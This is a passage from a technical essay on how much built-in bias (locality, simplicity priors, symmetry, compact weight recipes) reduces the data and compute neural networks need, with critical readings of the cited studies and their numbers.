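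The saving from locality can be much larger in other settings. A 2021 study of kernel regression by Favero and colleagues, cited by Mori and Weber, found that locality determines the exponent at which error falls as data grow, while weight sharing does not change it. This fits the earlier results on dimension and symmetry, since learning a rule built from nine pixels at a time means covering nine dimensions instead of 64, while a finite set of shifts reduces the data needed only by a constant factor.

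### Too few examples or too little time

A network can also fail when it has plenty of data, because training can't find the answer in a reasonable time. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that convolutional and fully connected networks can differ in this way. In their problem, the inputs are strings of n bits, and the label depends only on k consecutive bits, where k is about log n.

For the convolutional network, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz allow any rule on those k bits and any distribution of inputs. The filters start with random weights of +1/k or −1/k and a threshold that lets each one respond to exactly one of the 2^k possible patterns. The second layer starts at zero and has separate weights for each position. With enough filters, every pattern is covered by at least one, and the second layer only has to learn a weighted sum. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data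 & Physics*, compare this to collecting coupons. For patterns of ten bits, covering all 1,024 takes about 7,700 random filters on average. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that, with enough filters, gradient descent succeeds in a time that grows as a fixed power of n.

The analysis of the fully connected network assumes that all inputs are equally likely, that the label is the parity of the k bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even), and that the distribution of starting weights doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. The consecutive bits are then no easier to find than any other k bits, and there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten bits out of 1,024. The parities of different choices are uncorrelated, so a random unit can't be noticeably correlated with more than a few of them. The error therefore hardly changes when the weights do, and gradient descent has no direction to follow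 unless the network is enormous.

The obstacle here is computation, not data. Picking out one of 3 × 10²³ parities takes 78 bits of information, so by the earlier calculation for parity rules, a learner with unlimited time would need about 83 examples for 95% confidence. If it knew that the ten bits were consecutive, it would need about 15. Locality saves only 68 examples, but it spares the learner an infeasible search through all those parities. The theorem itself is little guide to how much data is needed, because its guarantee for the convolutional network requires a number of examples that grows faster than n⁴, which is over a trillion for 1,024 bits.

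The result that fully connected networks fail has a narrower basis than the result that convolutional networks succeed. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that the fully connected network's gradient is tiny at the start of training, and concluded that training gets stuck. Lahoti and colleagues point out that this argument relies on the limited precision of computers and doesn't establish a minimum number of examples. The argument also applies only to gradient descent and similar methods. If the labels have no noise, a program could find the parity quickly by solving linear equations.

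This separation does not depend on weight sharing, since a locally connected network has the same guarantee. In one experiment, networks were given rows of handwritten digits labeled by the parity of the three middle digits. The convolutional and locally connected networks both did well at every row length, and the locally connected one did better. The fully connected network fell to chance on rows of 19 digits. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, the fully connected network did much better than the other two on short rows, and all three did poorly on long ones.

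### Evidence from photographs

The theorems all concern constructed tasks, and most also simplify the training. Li and colleagues tested their main idea on real images by labelling CIFAR-10 photographs according to which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. The convolutional networks consistently beat the fully connected ones, but this label has no practical use.

In the pixel-scrambling experiment, the convolutional network trained with the ordinary labels was far more accurate on normal photographs than the fully connected one. This gap was measured at only one training-set size, so we can't tell from it how many more photographs the fully connected network would need to match the convolutional one. The gap may depend on scale, since vision transformers, which assume much less about neighbouring pixels, can outperform convolutional networks when trained on large collections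 of images.

There is less evidence on how much locality and weight sharing each contribute. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz cite experiments from 2020 by Behnam Neyshabur in which locally connected networks sometimes matched convolutional ones, which suggests that locality matters more. Mori and Weber's results make that plausible, because photographs have strong correlations between positions. But Mori and Weber gave every pair of positions the same correlation, while in photographs it fades with distance. In October 2026 they still described the separate effects of locality and weight sharing on natural images as poorly understood. Measuring these effects would mean training fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks on increasing numbers of photographs and comparing how many each needs to reach the same accuracy.

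## How many bits of prior knowledge does a neural network carry?

The theorems on convolutional networks compare how much data different biases save, but they don't measure the size of any one bias. Counting the hypotheses gave that size directly for the mushroom rules, but it doesn't work for a large neural network, which can compute almost any function.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a random label from the ten classes, then trained standard networks on the relabelled photographs. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can only get them right by memorising them. The networks memorised the labels almost perfectly, with the same training settings as for the true labels.

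| Network | Weights | Accuracy on new photographs after training on true labels | Accuracy on training photographs with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% |

On ImageNet, a larger network memorised 95% of a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n inputs of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights are enough, a sixteenth of the number in Inception.

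If a network can fit any labelling of 50,000 photographs into ten classes, its hypothesis space contains at least 10^50,000 functions, and picking one out takes at least 166,000 bits. The finite-class formula from the first section then requires over 800,000 examples to guarantee Inception's error of 14%, which Inception reached with 50,000. Collecting more photographs doesn't help while the network can still memorise them all, because for n photographs the formula requires at least 2.3n/ε examples, which is always more than n.

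The usual ways of limiting a network's complexity don't explain the gap either. Penalizing large weights and training on randomly cropped images raised Inception's accuracy only from 85.8% to 89.1%.

The formula for soft biases avoids the problem because it depends only on the prior of the function the learner returns. A network that can compute 10^50,000 functions can still need little data, provided nearly all of them have a negligible prior. So we need to know how a network spreads its prior probability over functions.

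### How a network spreads its probability

Chris Mingard, Henry Rees and colleagues measured this spread in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, then changed it to see the effect on learning. They defined the prior of a function as the chance that a network with random weights computes it. To keep the problem manageable, they studied yes/no functions of seven yes/no attributes. Seven attributes give 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ functions, so a learner with no preferences needs 128 bits to specify each one.

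Their main network had ten layers of 40 units, and they drew its weights at random 100 million times. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of its 128 outputs. When σ, the typical size of the weights, is 1, the network strongly favours simple functions. Larger weights weaken this preference by pushing the network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

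Even at σ = 8, deep in the chaotic regime, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That is an advantage of 83 bits, so specifying one of them takes about 45 bits instead of 128. Even this bias isn't strong enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each function's prior probability falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. The network with σ = 1 came close to this. If the prior falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at complexity 120 is 2²⁰, or about a million, times the total at complexity 20, so a random network will nearly always compute a complicated function.

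Mingard and Rees's team next trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors on those 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 labels, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than a coin toss on the other inputs. The σ = 1 network made far fewer errors on those other inputs than the σ = 8 network when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

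We can compare the strength of the prior and the data in bits. A function that is wrong on an eighth of the inputs has about one chance in 5,000 of fitting 64 random examples, so the examples provide about 12 bits of evidence against it. If the prior favors this function over the true one by more than 12 bits, a learner that follows the prior is more likely to return it than the true one. This is why the σ = 1 network usually learned functions somewhat simpler than the target.

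Mingard and colleagues used this reasoning to predict the complexity of the functions that training finds. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the total prior probability of the functions at that level by the chance that the few most accurate of them would fit m random examples. The first factor comes from untrained networks and the second from the target alone, so the prediction requires no training. It reproduced the main trends in 1,000 training runs for both values of σ, three targets and several training-set sizes. It doesn't predict which function a particular run will find.

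In another test they added a hard bias by excluding every function above a complexity limit. As they relaxed the limit, the error of the learner with no preferences rose steadily. The error of the σ = 1 network hardly changed, because its soft bias already steered it away from complex functions.

The evidence from real images is less direct, because these problems are too big for the full calculation and changing σ also affects how easily a network trains. Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs made more errors as σ or the number of layers increased. When a quarter or half of the digit labels were corrupted, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the smaller σ shrank, as it had with the seven-attribute functions. The successful prediction on small functions is the better reason to think that the prior is responsible.

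In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object to explanations of generalisation that rest on simplicity. Classical theorems show that a learner generalises if its class of functions is small, and calling a small class "simple" is harmless. Newer accounts instead use "simplicity" to mean some property of the individual function that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem links such properties to good generalisation, so calling them "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption.

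The formula for soft biases does link an individual function to its error, but only through the function's prior probability, whether or not the function is simple. So the objection is right that simplicity by itself explains nothing. The explanation also needs the functions people want to learn to be simple in the way networks favour. That is a fact about the data, and the earlier compression measurements on real labels give some evidence for it.

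### Measuring the bias that a task requires

It is impossible to list the functions of a photograph as one can list the functions of seven attributes. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, proposed a measure for larger tasks, the inductive bias complexity. It is minus the logarithm of the fraction of data-fitting hypotheses that also do well on new data:

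I = −log₂ P(test error ≤ ε, given that the hypothesis fits the training data).

If one in 1,024 of the hypotheses that fit the training data generalises, the task requires ten bits of bias. Unlike sample complexity, which is the number of examples a learner with a given bias needs, this measure is the amount of bias a learner needs when the number of examples is fixed.

Suppose the training set for the mushrooms with three attributes is a single poisonous mushroom that has all three, and the learner must get every other description right. Of all 256 functions, 128 fit the example and one is correct, so by this measure the task requires seven bits. If we keep the same task and data but consider only conjunctions, eight fit and one is correct, so the task requires three bits.

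The 2023 paper gave an upper limit on the number of bits required for realistic tasks. Functions with similar parameters give similar outputs, so any function that fits the training data and is close enough to the true one must also do well on test inputs near the training inputs. The fraction of functions this close is at most the fraction that generalise, so minus the logarithm of the first fraction is at least the number of bits required. The hypotheses were sums of waves, and for data of intrinsic dimension m, the number of waves up to a fineness M grows as M^m. Each wave has a coefficient that must be close to its true value, so the limit grows exponentially with m, as the number of cells did in the earlier section on dimensions.

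A year later, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, replaced the limit with an estimate. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample hypotheses that fit the training data, at least approximately.
2. Measure the test error of each one and fit a smooth curve to the distribution of errors.
3. Read from the curve the probability of an error at or below the target, and take minus its logarithm.

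They did this with two reference sets. The first was a sample of 100,000 kernel functions, which are flexible smooth curves through the training points. The second was 100 fully connected networks with nine hidden layers of 512 units, each trained from a different random start. The table gives the results in bits, next to the 2023 upper limits.

| Task | 2023 upper limit | Among kernel functions | Among neural networks |
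|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 4.41 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.48 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Unfamiliar characters (Omniglot) | 1.79 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The pendulum task differed slightly between the two papers. In the Omniglot task, the learner receives one example of each of five written characters and must classify a sixth image as one of them.

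For handwritten digits, good functions are about 2^2,530 times as common among trained networks as among kernel functions. In this sense, choosing a neural network over a kernel supplies about 2,530 of the 2,568 bits. For Omniglot it supplies only about 930 bits, because a plain network, unlike networks designed for such tasks, isn't built to compare the sixth image with the other five.

So we can't say how many bits digit recognition requires without naming the reference set. The columns differ by as much as a factor of 10¹⁴², but they don't contradict one another, since the first is an upper limit and the other two refer to different functions. The number of bits also depends on the target error. CIFAR-10 required only 7.2 bits among the same neural networks at the error rate of DenseNet, a strong convolutional network. The 327.3 bits in the table are for a lower error rate.

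### How far to trust the estimates

A sample of 100 networks can directly show only events with a probability of at least about 1 in 100, which is 6.6 bits. An estimate of 327.3 bits means that about one network in 10⁹⁸ would reach the target. The sample contains no such network, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve far beyond the data. The kernel estimates extrapolate even further, since 100,000 samples reach only 16.6 bits.

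Boopathy and colleagues fitted a chi-squared curve, which describes sums of squares of Gaussian quantities. This is well justified for kernel functions, whose predictions are weighted sums with Gaussian weights, but trained deep networks don't have this form. The theorem that bounds the method's error assumes that the curve is accurate on a logarithmic scale everywhere, including in the tail, and the samples are not enough to check this. According to the theorem, the sampling error also shrinks as 1/n for n hypotheses, but the inequality used in its proof gives only 1/√n.

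Even if the curve has the right shape, its width is uncertain. On the method's scale, 327.3 bits corresponds to a point about 21 standard deviations below the mean. With 100 samples, an estimate of a standard deviation is typically off by about 7%. An error of that size in either direction would change the result to 285 or 379 bits, so the digit after the decimal point is meaningless.

The figures for published networks such as DenseNet have another problem. The method requires squared errors, but most papers report accuracy, so Boopathy and colleagues set the squared error to one minus the accuracy. With ten classes, a learner that always gives each class a score of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.09, averaged over the ten scores. The conversion would give a network with 80% accuracy an error of 0.2, making it look worse than that constant guess. This may be why AlexNet scores zero bits on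 CIFAR-10, although Zhang and colleagues found it much more accurate than fully connected networks.

The order of the four tasks is more believable than the numbers because it is the same in all three columns. But the columns come from the same research group and use the same target errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The length of a recipe

Another way to count bits is to ask how short a recipe can specify useful starting wiring. This avoids the need to sample functions. A recipe of L bits picks out one of at most 2^L wirings, so L is the most that its author can have built in. (The recipe still needs something to read it, and the count leaves out whatever the reader contributes.)

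A spider can build a web without being taught, so its genome must carry enough information to produce the brain wiring it needs to do so. In 2024, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues compared the size of genomes with the information needed to list every connection in a brain (*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*).

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table recording whether each neuron connects to each of the others takes about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million bits, roughly 2,000 times as many. The human cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and listing their connections takes at least 10¹⁵ bits, which is enough for about 3,000 connections per neuron at 33 bits to identify each target. Shuvaev and colleagues put the human genome at roughly 10⁹ bits. Counting two bits for each of its three billion base pairs gives about 6 × 10⁹, but both figures amount to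 less than one bit per cortical neuron.

So the genome can't list the connections of the cortex, and must specify rules for making them. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. In the earlier count, even when a 64-node graph was known to be a wrapped grid, a learner still needed 287 bits to determine each node's position. Cells in a growing brain already have positions, so the genome doesn't have to encode them for a rule about neighbours to work.

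Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether short recipes can also specify wiring for particular tasks. They used a small network as the genome of a large one. Each unit in the large network has a binary label, and the small network takes the labels of two units as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of units generates all the large network's weights. The small network's weights are the recipe, so the recipe's length doesn't depend directly on the size of the large network.

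To find a good recipe, they trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and used the small network's output as the large network's next starting point. They repeated this 500 times. The table shows how accurate the generated networks were on new images before any further training.

| Task | Weights in large network | Weights in small network | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
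|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

A network with ordinary random weights scores 10% on both tasks. Shuffling the generated weights also reduced the initial accuracy on digits to 10%, so the recipe had captured which connections should be strong, not just the typical range of strengths. A video-game network with 3.3 million weights kept most of its skill when compressed nearly 3,600-fold.

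At 32 bits per weight, the 1,973 weights for digits come to about 63,000 bits. This is far more than the 37.6 bits in the previous table because the weights replace the training data, whereas the 37.6 bits are needed in addition to it. The labels of MNIST's 60,000 training digits could carry up to 199,000 bits, so the weights take fewer bits than a full list of the labels.

### What carries over to new tasks

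A recipe that keeps only the most general features of the wiring might also help with other tasks, but tests of this gave mixed results. A recipe learned from handwritten digits gave no advantage in recognising clothes, and a network starting from it learned slightly more slowly than one starting from random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that recognising digits was too easy to require general features.

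A recipe learned from CIFAR-10 photographs worked better for recognising house numbers, where it helped as much as copying all the trained weights but used 92 times fewer numbers. With only the first layer transferred, the network generated from the recipe reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the one with copied weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, presumably because those layers are specific to the original classes.

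The recipe also helped a simulated cheetah run. Networks trained in the ordinary way often learned tricks such as sliding the cheetah along on its back, and they adapted slowly when the researchers increased gravity by half. Networks generated from a recipe ran normally and adapted within several hundred attempts. The compression was only about fivefold and the comparison used few training runs, so the result is suggestive at most.

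On CIFAR-10, the task their recipe was made for, the generated networks started at a higher accuracy than networks with random weights and then improved along the same curve. The recipe therefore saved only the examples that a network with random weights would need to reach that starting accuracy.

### What a short recipe leaves open

The size of a genome limits how much wiring it can specify, but the genome may specify much less than that limit. The worm's genome has room to list the worm's connections 2,000 times, yet it may not list them even once. The human genome must also specify the rest of the body, and parts of the genome may have no function. So 10⁹ bits is compatible with either rich innate knowledge or almost none. To find out which, we have to study what animals can do before they learn, as the experiments did with networks.

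A recipe's length can also understate the knowledge built in, because some of that knowledge comes from whatever carries out the recipe. In the digit experiment, each pixel's label gave its row and column, in a code where neighbouring positions differ by one bit, so the small network was given the layout of the image from the start. Specifying the correct positions of 784 scrambled pixels takes about 6,400 bits, and the count of weights includes none of them. In an embryo, the chemistry of cells and the shape of the tissue similarly supply information that isn't in the recipe.

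The experiment differs from evolution in two ways. The researchers trained the small network on weights that the large one had learned, but animals don't write what they learn into their genes. The researchers also adjusted the recipe by gradient descent, which is much more efficient than random mutation and selection. The results show that short recipes for useful wiring exist, but not how easily evolution could find them.

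### From short recipes to guarantees

A short recipe also limits a network's error on new data. We can give a recipe of L bits a prior of 2^(−L), and the square-root formula from the first section becomes

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

For the digit recipe of 63,000 bits, with m = 60,000 and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.60. If the training error is 6%, like the test error, the formula guarantees an error below 66%. For the recipe with 613 weights, the guarantee is about 55%, which is tighter even though that network is less accurate. Guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so both guarantees are better than guessing, but weak.

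*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this approach for neural networks to work by Arora and colleagues in 2018 and Zhou and colleagues in 2019. Researchers have since shortened the recipes by storing each weight with fewer bits or by training only a few combinations of weights.

Storing fewer bits per weight isn't enough for large language models. At four bits per weight, the recipe still grows in proportion to the model. Developers commonly train on 20 tokens (pieces of words) per weight. At that ratio, the recipe takes 0.2 bits per token at every model size, so the guarantee never gets much closer to the training loss as models grow.

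*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter description of a trained model by encoding its training instead of its weights. A student model proposes samples of text, and a teacher model, itself trained on real text, picks the one that the student trains on next. Anyone with the student's starting weights, training program and the same random numbers can rebuild the trained student from the list of picks. Recording which of a thousand proposals was picked takes about ten bits, but if the student and teacher assign nearly the same probabilities to text, almost any proposal is suitable and recording the pick takes almost no bits.

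This recipe needs about one bit per weight for models trained at the 20-to-1 ratio, and fewer per weight for larger models. It gave the tightest guarantees so far for language models with billions of weights. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total to reach the same loss. The count covers what the student had to take from the teacher and excludes the architecture and training program, which are given in advance. A shorter recipe therefore suggests that the larger model's built-in bias suits the text better, although Qiu and colleagues point out that rebuilding a larger model also takes more computation.

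The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher it imitates. The length of the recipe is easy to calculate, but the time needed to write it out can grow exponentially with the disagreement between the two models.

An older and simpler estimate needs no teacher. A network predicts each new batch of labels before training on it, and we add up its prediction losses in bits. We then subtract the bits that the final network needs to encode the same labels, which leaves an estimate of how much information the network itself contains. Qiu and colleagues regard this as a rule of thumb, because nobody can rebuild the network from that many bits alone. Yang, Shi and colleagues have since proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) that the average of this estimate is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly.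 In their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error.

When a developer adapts an existing model, the recipe only has to describe the changes. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this to obtain accuracy guarantees for a language model with four billion weights, which they trained by rewarding correct answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They compressed each set of changes into a few numbers, each with five possible values. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the adapted model's actual score.

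For mathematics, with 456,285 training questions, the size of the penalty in their formula implies a recipe of roughly 5,000 to 8,000 bits. That is tiny for a model of this size because everything the original model had learned counts as prior knowledge and adds no bits to the recipe. The proof requires that prior knowledge to be independent of the training questions, but the questions come from public collections, so the original model may already have been trained on some of them. In that case, the guarantee would not strictly hold.

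## Does a built-in bias still pay when data and compute are plentiful?

A bias that saves examples is useful when examples are scarce. Whether it is still worth having when a learner can train on millions of them depends on how the saving changes as the data grow. For many learners, error falls with the number of examples n roughly as

error = A·n^(−β),

where A is a constant and β is the scaling exponent. A bias can change either number.

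A bias that only lowers A has the same effect as multiplying the data by a constant. A learner without the bias might need ten times as many examples to reach any given error, so anyone who can get that much data can do without the bias. The finite-class formula from the first section has this property because it divides the sample sizes for conjunctions and for all functions by the same target error, which leaves their ratio unchanged. A finite symmetry group also has this property, since it multiplies the effective data by the size of the group.

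If the bias raises β, the gap in the data needed widens as the target error falls. Suppose A is 1 and the bias raises β from 1/4 to 1/2. Reaching an error of 10% requires 100 examples with the bias and 10,000 without it, while reaching 1% requires 10,000 with it and 100 million without. The ratio grows from 100 to 10,000, and no fixed multiple of the data can make up for lacking the bias at every error level.

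### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case for learning structure rather than building it in. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs that relied on search or learning with far more computation eventually beat programs built on researchers' knowledge of the problem. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but that progress then levels off and the knowledge can even get in the way. He says designers should leave out knowledge of space, objects and symmetries, among other things, and build in only general methods for discovering such structure.

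If a bias has the effect of multiplying a learner's data by a constant factor, the learner stays ahead at every size of training set. A learner with a built-in bias usually levels off and falls behind only if the bias is false somewhere, as with the slightly broken symmetry in an earlier section, which left an error that no amount of data could remove. Rules of thumb about chess are often false, but the laws of physics treat all directions alike, so the history of chess programs is weak evidence about that kind of symmetry. Sutton also says in his own account of vision that modern networks keep "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", which are built-in symmetries.

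The argument relies on computation getting cheaper, which makes a constant-factor difference in compute easy to make up. A factor of 16 takes only four doublings of the compute a dollar buys. Data may not get cheaper at the same rate, particularly if each example requires a laboratory measurement.

### Forces between atoms

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested the two predictions on a symmetry that holds exactly in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025). Their networks predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which chemists otherwise get from slow quantum calculations. Rotating the molecule leaves the energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules, using each molecule once, and estimated how fast error falls when data are the only limit.

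All four networks pass messages between atoms. The plain network treats relative positions as ordinary numbers and has to learn how rotation changes them. The other three have the effects of rotation built in, but they represent the geometry in different ways.

| Network | What it works with | Data exponent | Data to halve the error | Data to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Relative positions, unconstrained | 0.31 | 9.4 times | 1,700 times |
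| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.39 | 5.9 times | 370 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 4 times | 100 times |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities (higher-order tensors) | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 22 times |

Each halving of the error therefore multiplies the plain network's disadvantage against eSEN by about 3.7, as expected if the exponent has changed. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave the model to discover symmetry, especially at large scale.

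Existing theory doesn't predict such a large effect. The average molecule in the training set has 27 atoms, and so 81 coordinates, of which rotations account for only three. Sharma and Kaplan argue that the exponent is inversely proportional to dimension, so removing three of the 81 dimensions should raise the exponent by about 4%. The measured increase was 26% for EGNN and 140% for eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out this mismatch and call for a new theory.

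The mismatch may also mean that symmetry isn't the main cause. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotation, yet their exponents range from 0.39 to 0.75. Most of the improvement comes from describing the geometry in more detail once the symmetry is in place. Within eSEN, using more detailed tensors improved the compute exponent without adding any symmetry. The networks also differ in their best depth, and the researchers took eSEN's training settings from earlier work but tuned those of the other networks. They left out ordinary transformers, which became unstable when scaled up on this task, so the comparison lacks the design that an advocate of scale would probably choose. The results are strong evidence that architecture can change the exponent, but they are weaker evidence that symmetry does.

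They also tried teaching the symmetry to the plain network through a penalty. Alongside each molecule, the network had to predict the right answer for five randomly rotated copies. The penalty slightly raised the data exponent but lowered the model-size exponent, and left the compute exponent unchanged. Each training step took six times as much compute, so at equal compute the error was about 30% higher than without the penalty.

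Rotated copies were more useful when molecules were scarce. With 1% of the data and 100 passes through it, the plain network eventually began to memorise, and its error stopped following the power law. When it trained on rotated copies, its error followed the same power law as with fresh data. The gap to eSEN still widened as compute grew, so in this test the copies made up for the missing molecules but did not improve the exponent.

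### Colliding objects

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about compute in an earlier study, *Does equivariance matter at scale?* They trained networks to predict the motion of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide, using the position of every object at two moments to predict its position at the next. They compared a standard transformer with one that has rotations, reflections and shifts built in. The two designs are otherwise as similar as possible, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one between the four molecular networks.

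Across a thousandfold range of compute, the symmetric transformer's error was about half that of the standard one. The compute exponents were 0.236 for the symmetric transformer and 0.268 for the standard one, with overlapping confidence intervals, which is consistent with a constant ratio between their errors. Error falls so slowly with compute that, according to the fitted curves, the standard transformer needs 9 to 21 times as much compute to match the symmetric one. If the central estimates were exact, the curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the study, but the confidence intervals are also consistent with the curves never meeting.

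These figures count arithmetic operations, but the symmetric network's software used the hardware less efficiently. One network could take up to ten times as long to train as another with the same count, which could cancel most of the advantage. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training hours as well as operations, and found that the more elaborate networks still improved faster.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both fitted the error as

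A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. If compute is proportional to N times D and we divide it in the best way, error falls with compute at an exponent of αβ/(α + β).

| Exponent | Objects, standard | Objects, symmetric | Molecules, plain | Molecules, eSEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (β) | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Model size (α) | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
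| Compute | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

The data exponents are similar across the two studies, and in both, the symmetric network's is about twice as large as that of the network without built-in symmetry. The studies differ on model size. The symmetric network also gained more from extra weights for molecules, which reinforced the improvement from data, but it gained less for objects, which cancelled that improvement. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their symmetric network can represent free fall with very few weights, so small versions already do well, while predicting collisions precisely takes many more. If so, the constant factor depends on the specific task and architecture, and we can't expect it elsewhere.

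In these fits, more data also means longer training, because the networks trained on nearly every example only once. In a separate test, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute and varied the number of different examples. The symmetric network's lead over the standard transformer shrank as the number of examples grew. Even with few examples, the standard transformer did as well as the symmetric network when it trained for thousands of passes on randomly rotated and shifted copies. No scaling law the team tried fitted these results.

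*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) provides evidence for the opposite view. It describes a network in which each atom has its own coordinate axes, which rotate with the molecule. Giving all atoms one shared set of random axes makes the same network an ordinary one trained on rotated copies, so nothing else differs. On the small molecules of QM9, the version with built-in symmetry improved more steeply as data grew, while the version trained on rotated copies was sometimes better with little data. This supports the view that built-in symmetry changes the exponent relating error to the amount of data, and contradicts the common belief that it helps most when data are scarce. The comparison covers only two chemical properties and one modest dataset.

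Training on rotated copies still requires the designer to know that rotation is a symmetry. The designer supplies that knowledge through the data instead of leaving the learner to discover it. When this works as well as building in the symmetry, it shows that the knowledge doesn't have to be in the architecture, but supplying it through data takes extra computation.

### AlphaFold 3 and what transformers learn easily

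Many designers now accept that tradeoff and leave symmetry out of the architecture. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had rotational symmetry built in. Its 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, dropped the constraint and trained on randomly transformed copies instead. Brehmer and colleagues report that the developers of AlphaFold 3 and of a program for predicting the shapes of small molecules found no benefit from symmetric architectures. By October 2026, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues could list several more systems for molecules and materials that had followed, in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026). These systems show that excellent results don't require a symmetric architecture, but we can't infer from them how much data or compute one would have saved, because AlphaFold 3 also changed much else.

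Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested which symmetries a transformer can learn from a limited number of transformed copies of each example. They trained a very small transformer to classify clouds of points, such as points on the surfaces of computer-made models of furniture. It needed only a few copies of each example to learn to ignore rotations, shifts or changes of size. It needed many more for transformations that distort angles, such as shearing, and never learned to ignore those as well as it ignored the others. Combinations were also harder to learn than single transformations. On the furniture data, the network could learn rotations and shifts separately but had more trouble with both at once.

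The reason lies partly in how attention works, the step in which a transformer decides how much each point should influence each other point. For points x_i and x_j, the score behind that decision has the form

x_i·B·x_j,

where training sets the matrix B. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product of the two points, which rotation doesn't change. So the network can ignore rotation by learning one simple matrix. After training with 16 rotated copies of each example, the pattern of attention on new objects hardly changed as the researchers turned them.

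A transformer that learns rotation from a few copies therefore still has a built-in bias. Its designers built it for language, but its arithmetic happens to suit this symmetry. The standard transformer in the collision study also had built-in structure. Like the model it was compared with, it ignored the order of the surfaces in its input, and it moved each object as a rigid whole, which greatly improved the predictions in early trials.

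### When the data cover only some orientations

Scaling laws describe performance on new examples of the same kind as the training data. If the training data cover only some orientations, the learner has no direct evidence about the others, and more of the same data won't provide any.

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained small networks on a limited range of orientations, such as a quarter turn, to predict how a scene changes after an action. If the world and the network share the symmetry, the error must be the same in every orientation, because rotating the scene rotates the prediction and the truth together and keeps the distance between them the same. For an unconstrained network, the error in the worst unseen orientation was 13 times the error in the familiar ones in two dimensions and 17 times in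 three. On recordings of a real robot arm, the ratio was 11, even though the unconstrained network was 4.5 times as large as the symmetric one.

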